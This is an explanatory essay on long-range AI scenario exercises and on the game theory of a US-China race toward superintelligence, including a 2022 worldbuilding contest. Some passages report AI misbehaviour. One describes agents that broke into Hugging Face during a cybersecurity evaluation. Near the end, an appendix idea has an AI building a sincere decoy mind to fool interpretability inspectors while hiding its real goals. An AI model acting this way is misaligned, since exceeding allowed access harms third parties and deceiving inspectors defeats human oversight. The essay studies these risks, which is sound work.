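# How long-range scenario exercises imagine avoiding AI arms races and great-power war

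## What scenario exercises are and what they can show

A scenario exercise is a structured account or game of a possible future, used to think through choices and not necessarily to predict. Armed forces, climate bodies and pandemic-preparedness offices all use them. In the past few years, several groups have written or played scenarios involving very capable AI, some reaching a decade or more ahead. Writers who give such a scenario a good ending have to explain why the major powers, each afraid that another would get the technology first, did not fight over it. Their explanations include reformed international institutions, treaties that inspectors can check, threats against data centres, shared wealth, a single joint project or dominant leader, better crisis communication, and AI systems that themselves keep the peace. How far readers can rely on any of these explanations depends partly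 on the kind of exercise it comes from.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best people at nearly all of them. Some writers expect superintelligence soon after AGI, because AI systems could take over the research that improves AI. The very fast progress that would follow is called an intelligence explosion. Its speed would depend partly on compute, the hardware and processing power that developers use to train and run AI. Compute also matters militarily, because most of it sits in very large buildings that a rival could locate and bomb.

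Great-power war means direct armed conflict between the strongest states, above all the United States and China. Proxy wars and hacking don't count, so a future without great-power war can still be quite violent. An arms race is a competition to build military power in which each side acts mainly from fear that the other will get ahead. States can end up in one without wanting it because of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival less safe. The rival responds in kind, which leaves both worse off even if neither meant to attack.

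A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. Faster economic growth can be enough to create one. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post about one of the scenarios below, describes two economies that grow at different rates because of AI. If the United States grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise by a factor of 2.5/2, or 1.25, every year. From an equal start, the American economy would be about nine times larger after ten years, and the United States could crush China. Fear of that gap could start an arms race even if both countries were getting richer faster than ever before.

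### Kinds of exercise

*Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide to futures studies, sorts scenarios by whether the user needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a target set in advance. The AI exercises fit this scheme fairly well, although played games don't fit neatly into one type.

Backcasting, which suits people who already have a goal, fixes an end state and then works out how the world could have reached it. The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* gave entrants a 2045 in which AGI had existed for at least five years and no major war had happened, and asked for the history in between. The organisers wanted plausible and consistent worlds, and told entrants not to confine themselves to the most probable ones. Because peace was a condition of entry, the number of peaceful entries is not evidence of how likely peace is. The entries show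 which routes to peace people can describe without contradicting themselves, and where they have to leave the details vague.

A forecast starts from the present and runs forwards. For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the period up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (games in which people play governments or companies responding to a developing situation) and comments from more than 100 people. Their stated goal was "predictive accuracy", and they did not steer towards a particular ending. They then added a second branch to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. That branch is closer to backcasting than the rest of the work, so its hopeful developments deserve somewhat less credit as predictions.

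One advantage of a forecast is that readers can score it later. People have begun scoring *AI 2027*, and they disagree about the results. One estimate put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. In an exchange about it on the blog Second Thoughts, one participant objected that the figure mostly reflects things like benchmark scores and data-centre construction. "Uplift", the speed-up people get from using AI, had reached only 17% of the predicted level. None of these measures concerns diplomacy or war, so even a good score on them would be little evidence that the scenario has the politics right.

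In a recommended path, the writers describe what they think people should do, then try to work out honestly what would follow. The main example is *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. The project calls the plan "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but says the effects it depicts after governments adopt the plan are predictions. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of *AI 2040*, America makes only good choices by narrative fiat, while everyone else behaves naturally, which includes trying to thwart America when they have a reason to.

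In a role-play game, no single writer controls all the characters. In Intelligence Rising, which grew out of academic work on AI futures, players act as governments and AI companies, and their interactions produce the story. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* points out that each participant in such a game pursues the goals of an assigned role, so the story is less likely to depend on somebody conveniently ignoring their own interests. But a player who orders a missile strike doesn't face its consequences, and the game cannot reproduce what a president would feel at that moment.

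Government foresight usually avoids backing any one future. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science), covers security and geopolitics among other subjects. It combines six "critical uncertainties", factors that are important to the future of AI but that nobody can yet predict, into five contrasting narratives. GO-Science expects the real future to mix elements of several of them. It deliberately left British policy out of all five so that officials can test a proposed policy in each. A 2030 horizon is too short to settle much about lasting peace, but using several narratives lets officials examine whether a policy would still work under different conditions, which a single storyline does not.

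### Scenario scrutiny

Most proposals for handling advanced AI are stated as principles. The AI Futures Project argues that many of them fail "scenario scrutiny", which means trying to write a plausible, detailed story in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given what the others are doing and the limits it faces. If a government in the story passes up a move that would obviously benefit it, the writer should explain why.

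Several of the project's examples are directly relevant to war between great powers. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational development of AGI" may find, when they have to describe how it would work in practice, that they have only expressed approval of democracy. In response to "Beat China in an AGI race", the project borrows a question from the writer Gwern: then what? Suppose the United States gets AGI, and China declares an emergency and needs a year to catch up. Washington could use the year to hack Chinese AI programmes, threaten air strikes, sell China a licence, or simply enjoy the growth until the rival systems arrive. These choices lead to very different outcomes, and the slogan doesn't specify which to take. Legal liability for AI developers might prevent some risky product launches, but it offers little help to a company that doubts its most powerful system is safe,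 has a two-month lead over a Chinese competitor, and must decide whether to carry on.

The same reasoning applies to international agreements. States that would race by default will probably look for ways to break out of an agreement, so a story in which no state tries this omits a likely problem. The project's writers caught a related mistake while drafting *AI 2040*. They wanted the United States and China to pause before either had an AI that could outdo the best human programmers. But a robust pause would need verification, meaning ways for each party to check that the others keep the agreement, and they realised that much of the necessary technology did not exist. They therefore added a crash programme for verification earlier in the story and changed their real policy priorities to match. This is the best evidence that the method is useful, although it comes from the method's own advocates.

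Passing the test proves little by itself, as the project accepts. It compares a scenario to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid: a client should insist on seeing one but not award the contract just because it exists. Writing the story also has drawbacks. A narrative does not mark which events its authors are confident about and which they picked because something had to happen. People also tend to rate a sequence of events they have imagined in detail as more likely than ones they have not, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic. The project's remedy is to write many scenarios from different starting points and prefer policies that would work in a good number of them.

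The equilibrium test has a weakness when the subject is war. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's essay, one reader objected that leaders often act from ego or whim, and that a public insult could shift American policy massively without changing any national interest. The essay does allow for ignorance and failures of coordination, provided the writer makes them explicit. But a writer who revises a story until every government acts sensibly may well remove the misread radar signal or the wounded pride, which are among the ways wars could start.

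### The objection from many steps

A story detailed enough for scenario scrutiny has many steps in it, and every added step lowers the probability of the whole. *burdensome details*, a short text on the Alignment Forum, states the rule of probability behind this: "A and B" is less probable than A alone, even when the extra detail makes the story sound more plausible. For a chain of *n* steps,

P(whole story) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step *n*, given all the earlier steps).

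A scenario with ten steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it, has only about an 11% chance of happening in full (0.8¹⁰), even though each step seems likely.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, made the argument with much lower probabilities. He supposed that the darker ending of *AI 2027* needs eight conditions, gave each a 5% chance, treated them as independent, and got 0.05⁸, or roughly four in a hundred billion. That figure depends almost entirely on his assumptions. Marcus considered 5% generous, and one of the conditions he thought unlikely was that AI agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025. Astral Codex Ten, whose author co-wrote *AI 2027* and is hardly a neutral judge, credits the scenario with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. The disagreement shows how much such a product changes when one or two of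 its factors are wrong.

Whether the steps are independent matters at least as much. Steps in a political story often share a cause. If an AI incident alarms both governments, a summit, money for verification and the admission of inspectors all become more likely. Suppose the first of ten steps has an 80% chance of success, and each later step has a 95% chance if the earlier ones succeed. The whole chain then has about a 50% chance. Fallbacks also improve the odds. If half of the failures in the original chain of 80% steps were recoverable, each step would effectively succeed 90% of the time and the whole chain about 35% of the time. Readers of a long scenario should therefore ask which steps depend on one another and what happens if one fails.

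The probability of a story also differs from the probability of its ending. "No great-power war by 2045" covers every route to that result, including those in which AI progress stalls or governments get by without a clear plan. An 11% chance for one peaceful story therefore does not imply an 89% chance of war. A detailed story of how war breaks out also becomes less likely as the probabilities of its steps are multiplied.

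Defenders of recommended paths also reply that nobody offered the path as a forecast. The AI Futures Project presents Plan A as what should happen and claims only that it is "plausible enough to aim for". Plan A's own authors give it low odds. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports individual estimates of 3–15%, while a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox gives 5–20% for Plan A "or something like it". Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, whose first reaction was that "too many low probability things have to go right". Hobbhahn then decided that he had mistaken a hard problem for an unrealistic plan. Low odds alone are not a reason to reject a plan, since the alternatives may have lower odds. A patient with a 10% chance of recovery under one treatment and 2% under every other should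 take the first.

That reply depends on being able to compare detailed proposals, which so far is mostly not possible. Larsen (2026) notes in *Plan A* that nobody has publicly worked through the rival proposals in nearly as much depth. These include an indefinite halt, caps on each country's stock of AI chips, and an international project modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. He would like to see each written out as a competing scenario.

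The reply also covers only part of what *AI 2040* claims. *AI 2040* recommends that governments adopt its plan, but it predicts what happens after they do, and the multiplication applies in full to that prediction. Readers cannot always tell the recommendations from the predictions. Zvi reports that Richard Ngo, who helped to criticise the scenario while the team was writing it, complained that it is hard to separate the events the team wants from those it included for realism. Larsen responded by pointing to a supplement that separates the two.

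Friedman argues that a stress test cannot simply assume the political transformation on which the policy depends. This objection is different from saying that the scenario is unlikely, and it applies even if the scenario is a recommendation rather than a forecast. He is right about what such a test leaves out, but the exercise can still be useful. A scenario that assumes a wise American president can still be used to examine whether China would sign, whether either side could cheat, and how long the deal might last. It cannot show whether an American president would propose the deal, or whether Congress, the courts and the companies that own the data centres would go along.

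## How a race for advanced AI could lead to war

Countries often compete over technologies without fighting. Writers who expect advanced AI to be different usually argue that it could give one country a decisive strategic advantage. A government that expects a rival to gain this advantage has a reason to attack before that happens. It also has reasons to fight over the supply of chips, assume the worst about ambiguous signals, and cut safety work short. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss all of these routes to war in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They add that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make states quick to use force in a crisis.

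### Attacking before the rival gets stronger

A preventive attack is one a state launches because it expects its rival to be stronger later. The political scientist James Fearon, whose work Rendall and colleagues cite, developed a bargaining theory of why such an attack can be rational even though war is wasteful. War destroys part of what the two states are fighting over, so some peaceful division should leave both better off. They can still fail to reach it if they disagree about who would win, or if one cannot trust the other to honour the division later.

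Suppose a state that is falling behind has a 50% chance of winning a war today, but would have only a 10% chance once its rival has much better AI. In either war, it would lose the equivalent of 20% of the stake through fighting. Fighting now is worth 50% − 20% = 30% of the stake, so the state should accept peace only if it can expect to keep at least 30% later. But fighting later would be worth 10% − 20% = −10%, so the state could no longer credibly threaten war, and the rival could offer it very little. Even if the rival sincerely promises 30% today, nothing would hold it to that promise once it was stronger. A government that understands this may choose war, even though both countries would do better if the rival kept its word.

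Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to slow its AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place.

The result depends heavily on the cost of war. If war cost 50% of the stake, fighting now would be worth nothing and any peaceful offer would be better. A nuclear war would cost far more, so Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. In support, they cite *The risks of preventive attack in the race for advanced artificial intelligence*, a 2025 working paper by Burdette and Demelash for RAND, an American research organisation. They also point out that cyberattacks might not stop a rival's AI programme, and that without concrete evidence of superintelligence, leaders will probably dismiss it as science fiction.

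Instead of all-out war, though, a government could choose a limited strike and accept some risk of escalation. A strike that directly loses 10% of the stake and has a 10% chance of destroying everything has an expected loss of roughly 20%, which brings back the original calculation. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as a case in which the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war. They think a state would be especially likely to do so again if it could see that the other side's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. At about that point, leaders' disbelief in superintelligence would no longer protect against war. Advocates of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) hope that the threat of sabotage would deter a bid for dominance in the first place.

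### Strike plans and Taiwan in "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a scenario in which two governments come to consider attacks through a series of moves that each side regards as defensive. In February 2027, China steals the weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) of the best system built by OpenBrain, a fictional American company. The US president authorises cyberattacks on OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has already moved 40% of its AI computing power to a heavily protected site. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan.

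By August, an intelligence explosion is under way. American defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent unable to defend itself in cyberwarfare. The White House tightens chip export controls and prepares to hand other American companies' data centres to OpenBrain if America's lead is threatened. That would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. The White House also asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort. Diplomats consider an arms-control treaty, but Washington prefers to extend its lead, and Chinese overtures fail.

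Here the United States orders the strike plan, even though it is ahead. Fearon's theory might suggest that the plan should come from China, which has 10% of the world's compute and whose AI speeds up its research tenfold, compared with 25-fold in America. But a leader can also expect to decline if it thinks its rival might catch up through theft or better algorithms. The plan is weak evidence that a strike would follow, because armed forces plan for many wars they never expect to fight. It is more worrying in combination with the rejected treaty, because if the American lead started to shrink, the president would have a military option ready but no diplomatic one.

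China's military options in the scenario centre on Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 80% of America's AI chips. Some Communist Party members raise a blockade or invasion as early as mid-2026, and hawks return to the idea in August 2027. Export controls probably strengthen their argument, because a China that already cannot buy the best Taiwanese chips would lose less if the factories stopped, while America would still lose a great deal.

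However, a blockade would stop the supply of new chips but would not shut down existing data centres. If an intelligence explosion took only a few months, a blockade might come too late to affect it, so this route seems more plausible in a race that lasts several years. Rendall and colleagues make the more modest claim that an AI race would add to existing tensions and make a Taiwan crisis more likely to lead to war. They also note that American policy has been less consistent than in such stories. The United States has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for instance by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

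### Misread signals

Two states can also fight because they disagree about who would win. If each believes it has a 75% chance of victory, and war would bring each of them losses worth 20% of the stake, each will insist on at least 55% of the stake, so no peaceful division can satisfy both.

AI makes this kind of disagreement more likely. Governments can count a rival's missiles or planes but have no comparable way to measure its AI capability, and Rendall and colleagues describe existing assessments as imprecise and often wrong. A hidden cyberattack could leave a government confident in forces that its opponent has already compromised. Babic and Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), worry that communication will break down and that each side would then overestimate the threat from the other and respond accordingly.

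The danger is greatest with nuclear weapons. Deterrence relies on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that AI could help a state find its opponent's warheads, missiles and submarines, which would make a disarming strike more feasible. Even the impression that a rival could do this might undermine deterrence. A government that feared losing its weapons would put them on higher alert and be more likely to take ambiguous warnings seriously. Faster military decisions would also leave leaders less time to call each other.

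Fearon doubts that AI could neutralise nuclear deterrents, because he expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others think espionage would quickly erase any such advantage. They may be right, but the government that felt threatened would have to believe them, probably in the middle of a crisis.

### Accidents after safety cuts

A country racing to build advanced AI has less time to find out whether its systems are safe. For example, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if racing doubles the speed of AI development, each generation of AI is available for half as long before a more capable one replaces it. Researchers therefore learn less about safety at every level of capability. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for outsiders to notice mistakes and for rival countries to share solutions.

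An accident could lead to war if a rival mistakes it for an attack. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems sometimes knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. OpenAI's technical report also shows how slowly a developer can work out what its own systems have done. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. If similar agents got into a Chinese military network during a Taiwan crisis, Beijing might have to decide how to respond before anyone in America knew what had happened.

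A visible accident could also frighten both governments into slowing down. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how quickly they can establish the cause and whether they already expect an attack.

### When racing pays

These dangers give both countries reasons to hold back, but each also has to consider what happens if the other does not. Take a game with two states and made-up payoffs. If both hold back, each gets 3. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. If both race, each gets 2. Any race also carries a chance *p* of a catastrophe, such as a war or a loss of control over AI, that leaves both with 0. The American payoff comes first in each cell:

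| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 1 × (1 − *p*), 4 × (1 − *p*) |
| **United States races** | 4 × (1 − *p*), 1 × (1 − *p*) | 2 × (1 − *p*), 2 × (1 − *p*) |

If China holds back, the United States gets 3 by also holding back and 4 × (1 − *p*) by racing, so racing is better when *p* is below 25%. If China races, the United States gets 1 × (1 − *p*) by holding back and 2 × (1 − *p*) by racing, so racing is better unless *p* is 100%. Below 25%, racing is therefore the dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever the rival does. China faces the same payoffs, so the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race. With *p* at 10%, each expects 1.8, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

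Above 25%, each state does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate but can each catch a rabbit alone. Babic and Wong think global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race.

The outcome then depends on assurance, meaning each state's confidence that its rival will hold back. If *p* is the risk of catastrophe, a state should hold back when it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is greater than (1 − *p*)/3*p*. This threshold is about 78% when the risk of catastrophe is 30%, 50% when the risk is 40%, and about 33% when the risk is 50%. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) makes a similar point: restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. The governments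 need not like or trust each other if they have some other source of confidence.

The results also depend on how a government values each outcome. If it sees losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, and so worth 0 rather than 1, it needs to be 67% confident rather than 50% when the risk is 40%. But many people would consider human extinction far worse than coming second. If the catastrophe were worth −6, racing would stop being dominant at a 10% risk.

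The two governments may also disagree about the risk, and a race can start even if only one of them thinks it is low. Suppose the United States puts the risk at 10% and China puts it at 40%. The United States will race whatever China does. If China realises this, it will race too, because it estimates a payoff of 1.2 from racing and 0.6 from holding back.

A Lowy Institute commentary describes Washington and Beijing as trapped in a "suicide region", where both know the technology is unsafe but fear the other getting it first even more. It argues that ignoring the risk is rational because the whole world shares it while only the winner gets the prize. The game suggests that this is only partly right. A state that races alone still suffers any catastrophe it causes, and it loses by racing if the chance of catastrophe is above 25%. The argument is stronger if the rival is already racing, because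 holding back then does not remove the danger.

A race between two states is probably riskier than one state racing alone, since close competition leaves less room for caution, but the example so far has treated the risks as equal. Suppose instead that the risk is 30% if one state races and 70% if both do. If the rival holds back, a state gets 3 from restraint and 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 from racing. If the rival races, it gets 0.7 from restraint and 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 from racing. Restraint is now better in both cases, so a state should hold back even if it has no confidence that its rival will. But the margin is thin. If the risk when both race were 60%, racing against a racing rival would give 0.8, and a state would again need assurance that its rival would hold back.

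An arms race doesn't have to end in war. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* separates the decision to build nuclear weapons from the decision to use them. In its example, building them lowers a state's payoff by 1, and a state that has them first takes 2 from the other. Each state does best to build, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had. The decision to use the weapons is more like a stag hunt, because each side prefers mutual restraint as long as it can count on the other to hold back. Two countries could likewise race to build powerful AI without fighting, although the dangers described above would make that harder.

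### The case for racing and the case against it

Supporters of racing generally believe that the rival will race whatever happens, or that nobody could tell if it stopped. The Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, believes China has already rejected a slowdown. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," Sacks said. If he is right, a government has little reason to trust its rival to hold back, and racing is usually the best reply even in a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate if the other does. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), written for RAND, begins with a similarly bleak model, a prisoner's dilemma that the United States and China play once. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages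 the other. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheating, so a one-off game probably overstates the problem.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more ambitious case in 2024. He argued that a healthy lead would let the United States give up some of it to work on safety during an intelligence explosion, and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. If so, racing alone could be much safer than a close race. Suppose the risk is 10% when one state races and 70% when both do. Each state would then prefer to race if the other held back (a payoff of 3.6 against 3), but to hold back if the other raced (0.9 against 0.6). This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers steer towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Each government would have an incentive to convince the other that it would never stop,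 so the path to a safety agreement is unlikely to be calm.

Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would not launch a preventive war while the United States pulled ahead. The plan also assumes that the US government would care enough about safety to use its lead to improve it, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. Even if the plan worked, an American monopoly on superintelligence could help someone establish a dictatorship in the United States.

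*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Katzke and Futerman, argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. To win, a state would have to avoid a preventive attack, keep control of its AI, and stop the people in charge of that AI from seizing power. All three problems get worse the more power superintelligence would confer, partly because rivals would have more to fear and a would-be dictator would have more to gain.

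Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing while accepting many of the premises used to support it. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the added risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because they doubt that being first would bring domination. A country might need a very large lead in capability to dominate, and its rivals could steal the leading model or sabotage the project. An intelligence explosion could create a large lead, but it would also increase the chance that nobody controlled the resulting AI.

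They conclude that racing is no longer dominant. That is true in the strict sense, but a purely self-interested state would still lean towards racing. If its rival holds back, racing and holding back both score 3, and if its rival races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0. They also claim that cooperation brings benefits of its own, which would break the tie in favour of holding back. They argue that the choices are not independent, because a country that races gives its rival a reason to race too. They take no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

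Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, supports the doubt about lasting leads by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He therefore thinks it makes no sense to give up safety rules for a short-lived advantage. This is decent evidence about ordinary AI progress, but it will not persuade someone who expects an intelligence explosion to break the pattern.

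An article in Lawfare argues that a close race makes a truce more attractive, because cooperation can help both countries get the technology at around the same time. In Fearon's terms, neither country would then have to fear that its chance of winning a war was about to fall from 50% to 10%. The argument is weaker when one country has a clear lead and expects to keep it.

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In the game above, restraint is rational regardless of what the rival does only if mutual racing is much riskier than racing alone. In a stag hunt, it is rational for a state that expects its rival to hold back. Their claim therefore depends on their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, which argues that governments can limit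 frontier AI development in ways that allow verification and independent audits. Sacks denies this, at least for China. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues more cautiously that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests under certain conditions, and treats whether those conditions exist now as a separate question.

### Whether the race exists

All of this assumes that China is racing, or soon will be. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the claim that China is racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance, calling it "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). He finds no support for it in public rhetoric or in the available evidence about investment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum added in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced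 AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that developers released many leading models openly.

Some of that evidence is now old. In September 2026, Associated Press reported that both countries were vying for a decisive advantage and that most of the leading American models were closed. It also reported that China was mainly pursuing wide adoption of cheaper, open models. This is serious competition, but not obviously a race to build superintelligence. Public evidence can't establish what Chinese leaders intend, and their intentions could change. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, China's leader avoids a major AI push for years, then fully commits to one in 2026.

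Rendall and colleagues worry that the American story could itself bring about such a change. In the stag hunt with a 40% risk of catastrophe, China should hold back as long as it thinks American restraint is more likely than not. Every American announcement that a race is under way gives Beijing a reason to lower that estimate. If China then starts racing, Americans who said it was racing all along will take this as proof.

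## How contestants in 2022 imagined peace until 2045

In January 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks and benefits of powerful technologies, launched its contest for peaceful histories of the years to 2045. The Millennium Project (2022), a network of futures researchers that entered the contest, reports about 500 registrations. The institute reports that 144 teams finished, with 352 members from 44 countries, and that 20 of those teams became finalists.

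### The contest and its rules

Besides peace, the rules required a steady but uneasy balance of power between the United States, the European Union and China, with India, Africa and South America rising quickly. The Future of Life Institute explained in an edit to the launch post that it had set these conditions so entrants would concentrate on how people might avoid wars, catastrophes and sudden shifts of power as AGI arrived.

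A full timeline had at least 48 events, with two or more for every year. Each team also wrote two short stories, made a piece of art, music or video, and answered a list of questions, mostly in fewer than 250 words each. One question asked how the world had "avoided major arms races and wars". At launch, this question covered only arms races and wars over AI, but the version that entrants answered covered all major arms races and wars. In 250 words, a team can name a mechanism and give an example or two, but can't follow each government's choices step by step, as scenario scrutiny would require.

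The organisers asked for hopeful futures because they thought that films and news coverage were overwhelmingly dystopian and that people cannot steer towards a good future without some picture of it. They also hoped to find policy ideas and new collaborators. Some of the institute's existing policy work had started at a similar event in 2019. Finally, they thought a vivid picture of disaster can make people react to the mere possibility of it, however improbable, and turn them against a technology altogether.

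Several commenters on the launch post thought no plausible world could satisfy the rules. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, which would make a recognisable world five years after AGI very unlikely. Another replied with a slower path, in which AGI is the technology that first produces growth of about 9% a year, enough to double the economy in eight years. If AGI arrives halfway through that doubling, the remaining four years and a two-year doubling after it leave at least six years before anything more extreme. The first group answered that even this would badly disrupt world politics.

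One of the organisers admitted that the rules were conservative. The aim was a future that was interesting but "not too interesting", so the contest kept most of the world as it was and had entrants change one thing at a time. The organiser also cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where the forecast at the time was about a 20% chance that the takeoff would last more than 60 months. If a faster takeoff would break the other rules, as the critics believed, the contest excluded futures with a combined probability of roughly 80% under that forecast.

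### Who won

The institute offered one first prize of $20,000, two second prizes of $10,000, five third prizes of $2,000 and ten fourth prizes of $1,000. With 18 ranked prizes for 20 finalists, winning a lower prize was little more of a distinction than being a finalist.

Mako Yass, a programmer and self-described "stray philosopher-designer" from Auckland, won first prize with "To Light". He told the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast that he entered mainly because others said the rules were impossible to meet. Seven researchers from two Cambridge centres shared second place. Their announcement, CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), calls their world "Meraki", but the institute presents it as "Core Central". "Hall of Mirrors", by Michael Vassar, Matija Franklin and Bryce Hidysmith, won a third prize, and The Millennium Project's team won a fourth. Jackson Wagner, who also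 wrote a guide to the finalists, won a prize with an entry numbered World 88.

### Better government, and then a scare

Wagner's route to peace starts with routine administration. In 2024, Beijing encourages local governments to automate their services. Most provinces make modest changes, but a few use AI models to set some tax rates, or combine AI research assistants with prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. The experiments go better than expected. Other countries copy them to keep up with their rivals' economic growth, and each reform makes the next one easier to pass.

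In one scenario, the US Congress no longer writes most laws by 2045. It sets a weighted index of measures such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP, and traders bet on whether a proposed law would raise the index. Under this system, which economists call futarchy, a law passes automatically if traders forecast a rise and the law respects a few basic limits.

None of this stops the arms race. Governments nationalise leading AI laboratories in the 2030s, and armed forces rush to adopt AI. In 2038, AI systems on both sides of the South China Sea respond to ambiguous manoeuvres by advising their commanders to take a more aggressive posture. Each side's moves set off the other's, and for about a day the United States and China each believe the other is invading. High-level talks end the crisis. Two years later, the major powers sign the Delhi Accords, which merge the top AI projects into one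 international programme to make superintelligence safe. Governments suppress advanced AI work outside the programme and control the supply of chips.

The reforms matter because they let governments respond well to the scare, which Wagner contrasts with the confused response to Covid-19. He has a point that a frightened government can do something useless. Public forecasts that both governments trusted might also narrow their disagreements about the risk of catastrophe. In the game described earlier, such disagreements were enough to start a race.

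But a more competent government is also better at racing. If the markets in both countries showed a 15% risk, each government in that game would still do better by racing, whatever the other did. The forecasts may also be poor on catastrophe, the subject that matters most. One commenter on the Future of Life Institute's launch post argued that people have little reason to forecast events, such as human extinction, after which their winnings would be worthless.

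Many people would have to agree to this route. Chinese leaders would have to tolerate provincial experiments, and members of Congress would have to hand over much of their power to a formula. Then the superpowers would have to merge their most valuable AI projects. Wagner expects them to do so because the far future is too strange for anyone to say which country would "win" it, but a government that expects to control the first superintelligence may believe that it would win. Timing is another difficulty, because Wagner himself says that improving governance takes so long that it might help a great deal in 2070 and hardly at all by 2030.

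### A warning from inside the AI

Yass expects machine-learning systems to start setting their own goals and seeking power at some point, quite abruptly. He told the Future of Life Institute that people usually get new things wrong at first, and that in this case they would not get a second try. In "To Light", AI developers therefore agree to inspect their systems before releasing them.

Researchers inspect an AI by reading what it expects to happen. They look inside it for patterns that match facts it must know, such as the sky being above the sea, and use them to work out how it stores the rest of its knowledge. They then query that store directly, because the part of the AI that produces speech is more likely to lie. They might ask whether anything like humans would still be walking around 100 years after the AI got unmonitored internet access. In the podcast's example, a team reports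 that a new AI expects humans to be extinct within 50 years of its release. The shock leads to a global alliance, and experts from many countries build a safe AGI together in highly secure virtual spaces.

The finding could turn the earlier game from a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt by raising both governments' estimates of the risk. An agreement to stop would then be worth having, but neither government could safely sign it without knowing that the other had stopped.

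The developer first has to report a result that could end its own project, and rival governments then have to believe the report. A Chinese official who sees alarming output from an American model might reasonably suspect a trick to slow China down. The finding would be much more persuasive if Chinese researchers could inspect a Chinese model and get the same result. That requires sharing the inspection tools before any alarming result appears, when neither government has much reason to trust the other's software.

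In a comment on Wagner's guide, Yass directed readers to an appendix that examines his proposals in "harsher light". His main worry there is that an AI expecting an inspection could turn most of its mind into a decoy that sincerely believes it cares about people, while a small hidden part kept the original goals and waited for release. Inspectors who sampled the AI's thoughts would almost always see the decoy's, which would be reassuring and easy to read. He argues that hiding the existence of humans from the AI would not help, because a good enough reasoner would infer that somebody had built the computer it was running on. He says he does not know how to prevent this.

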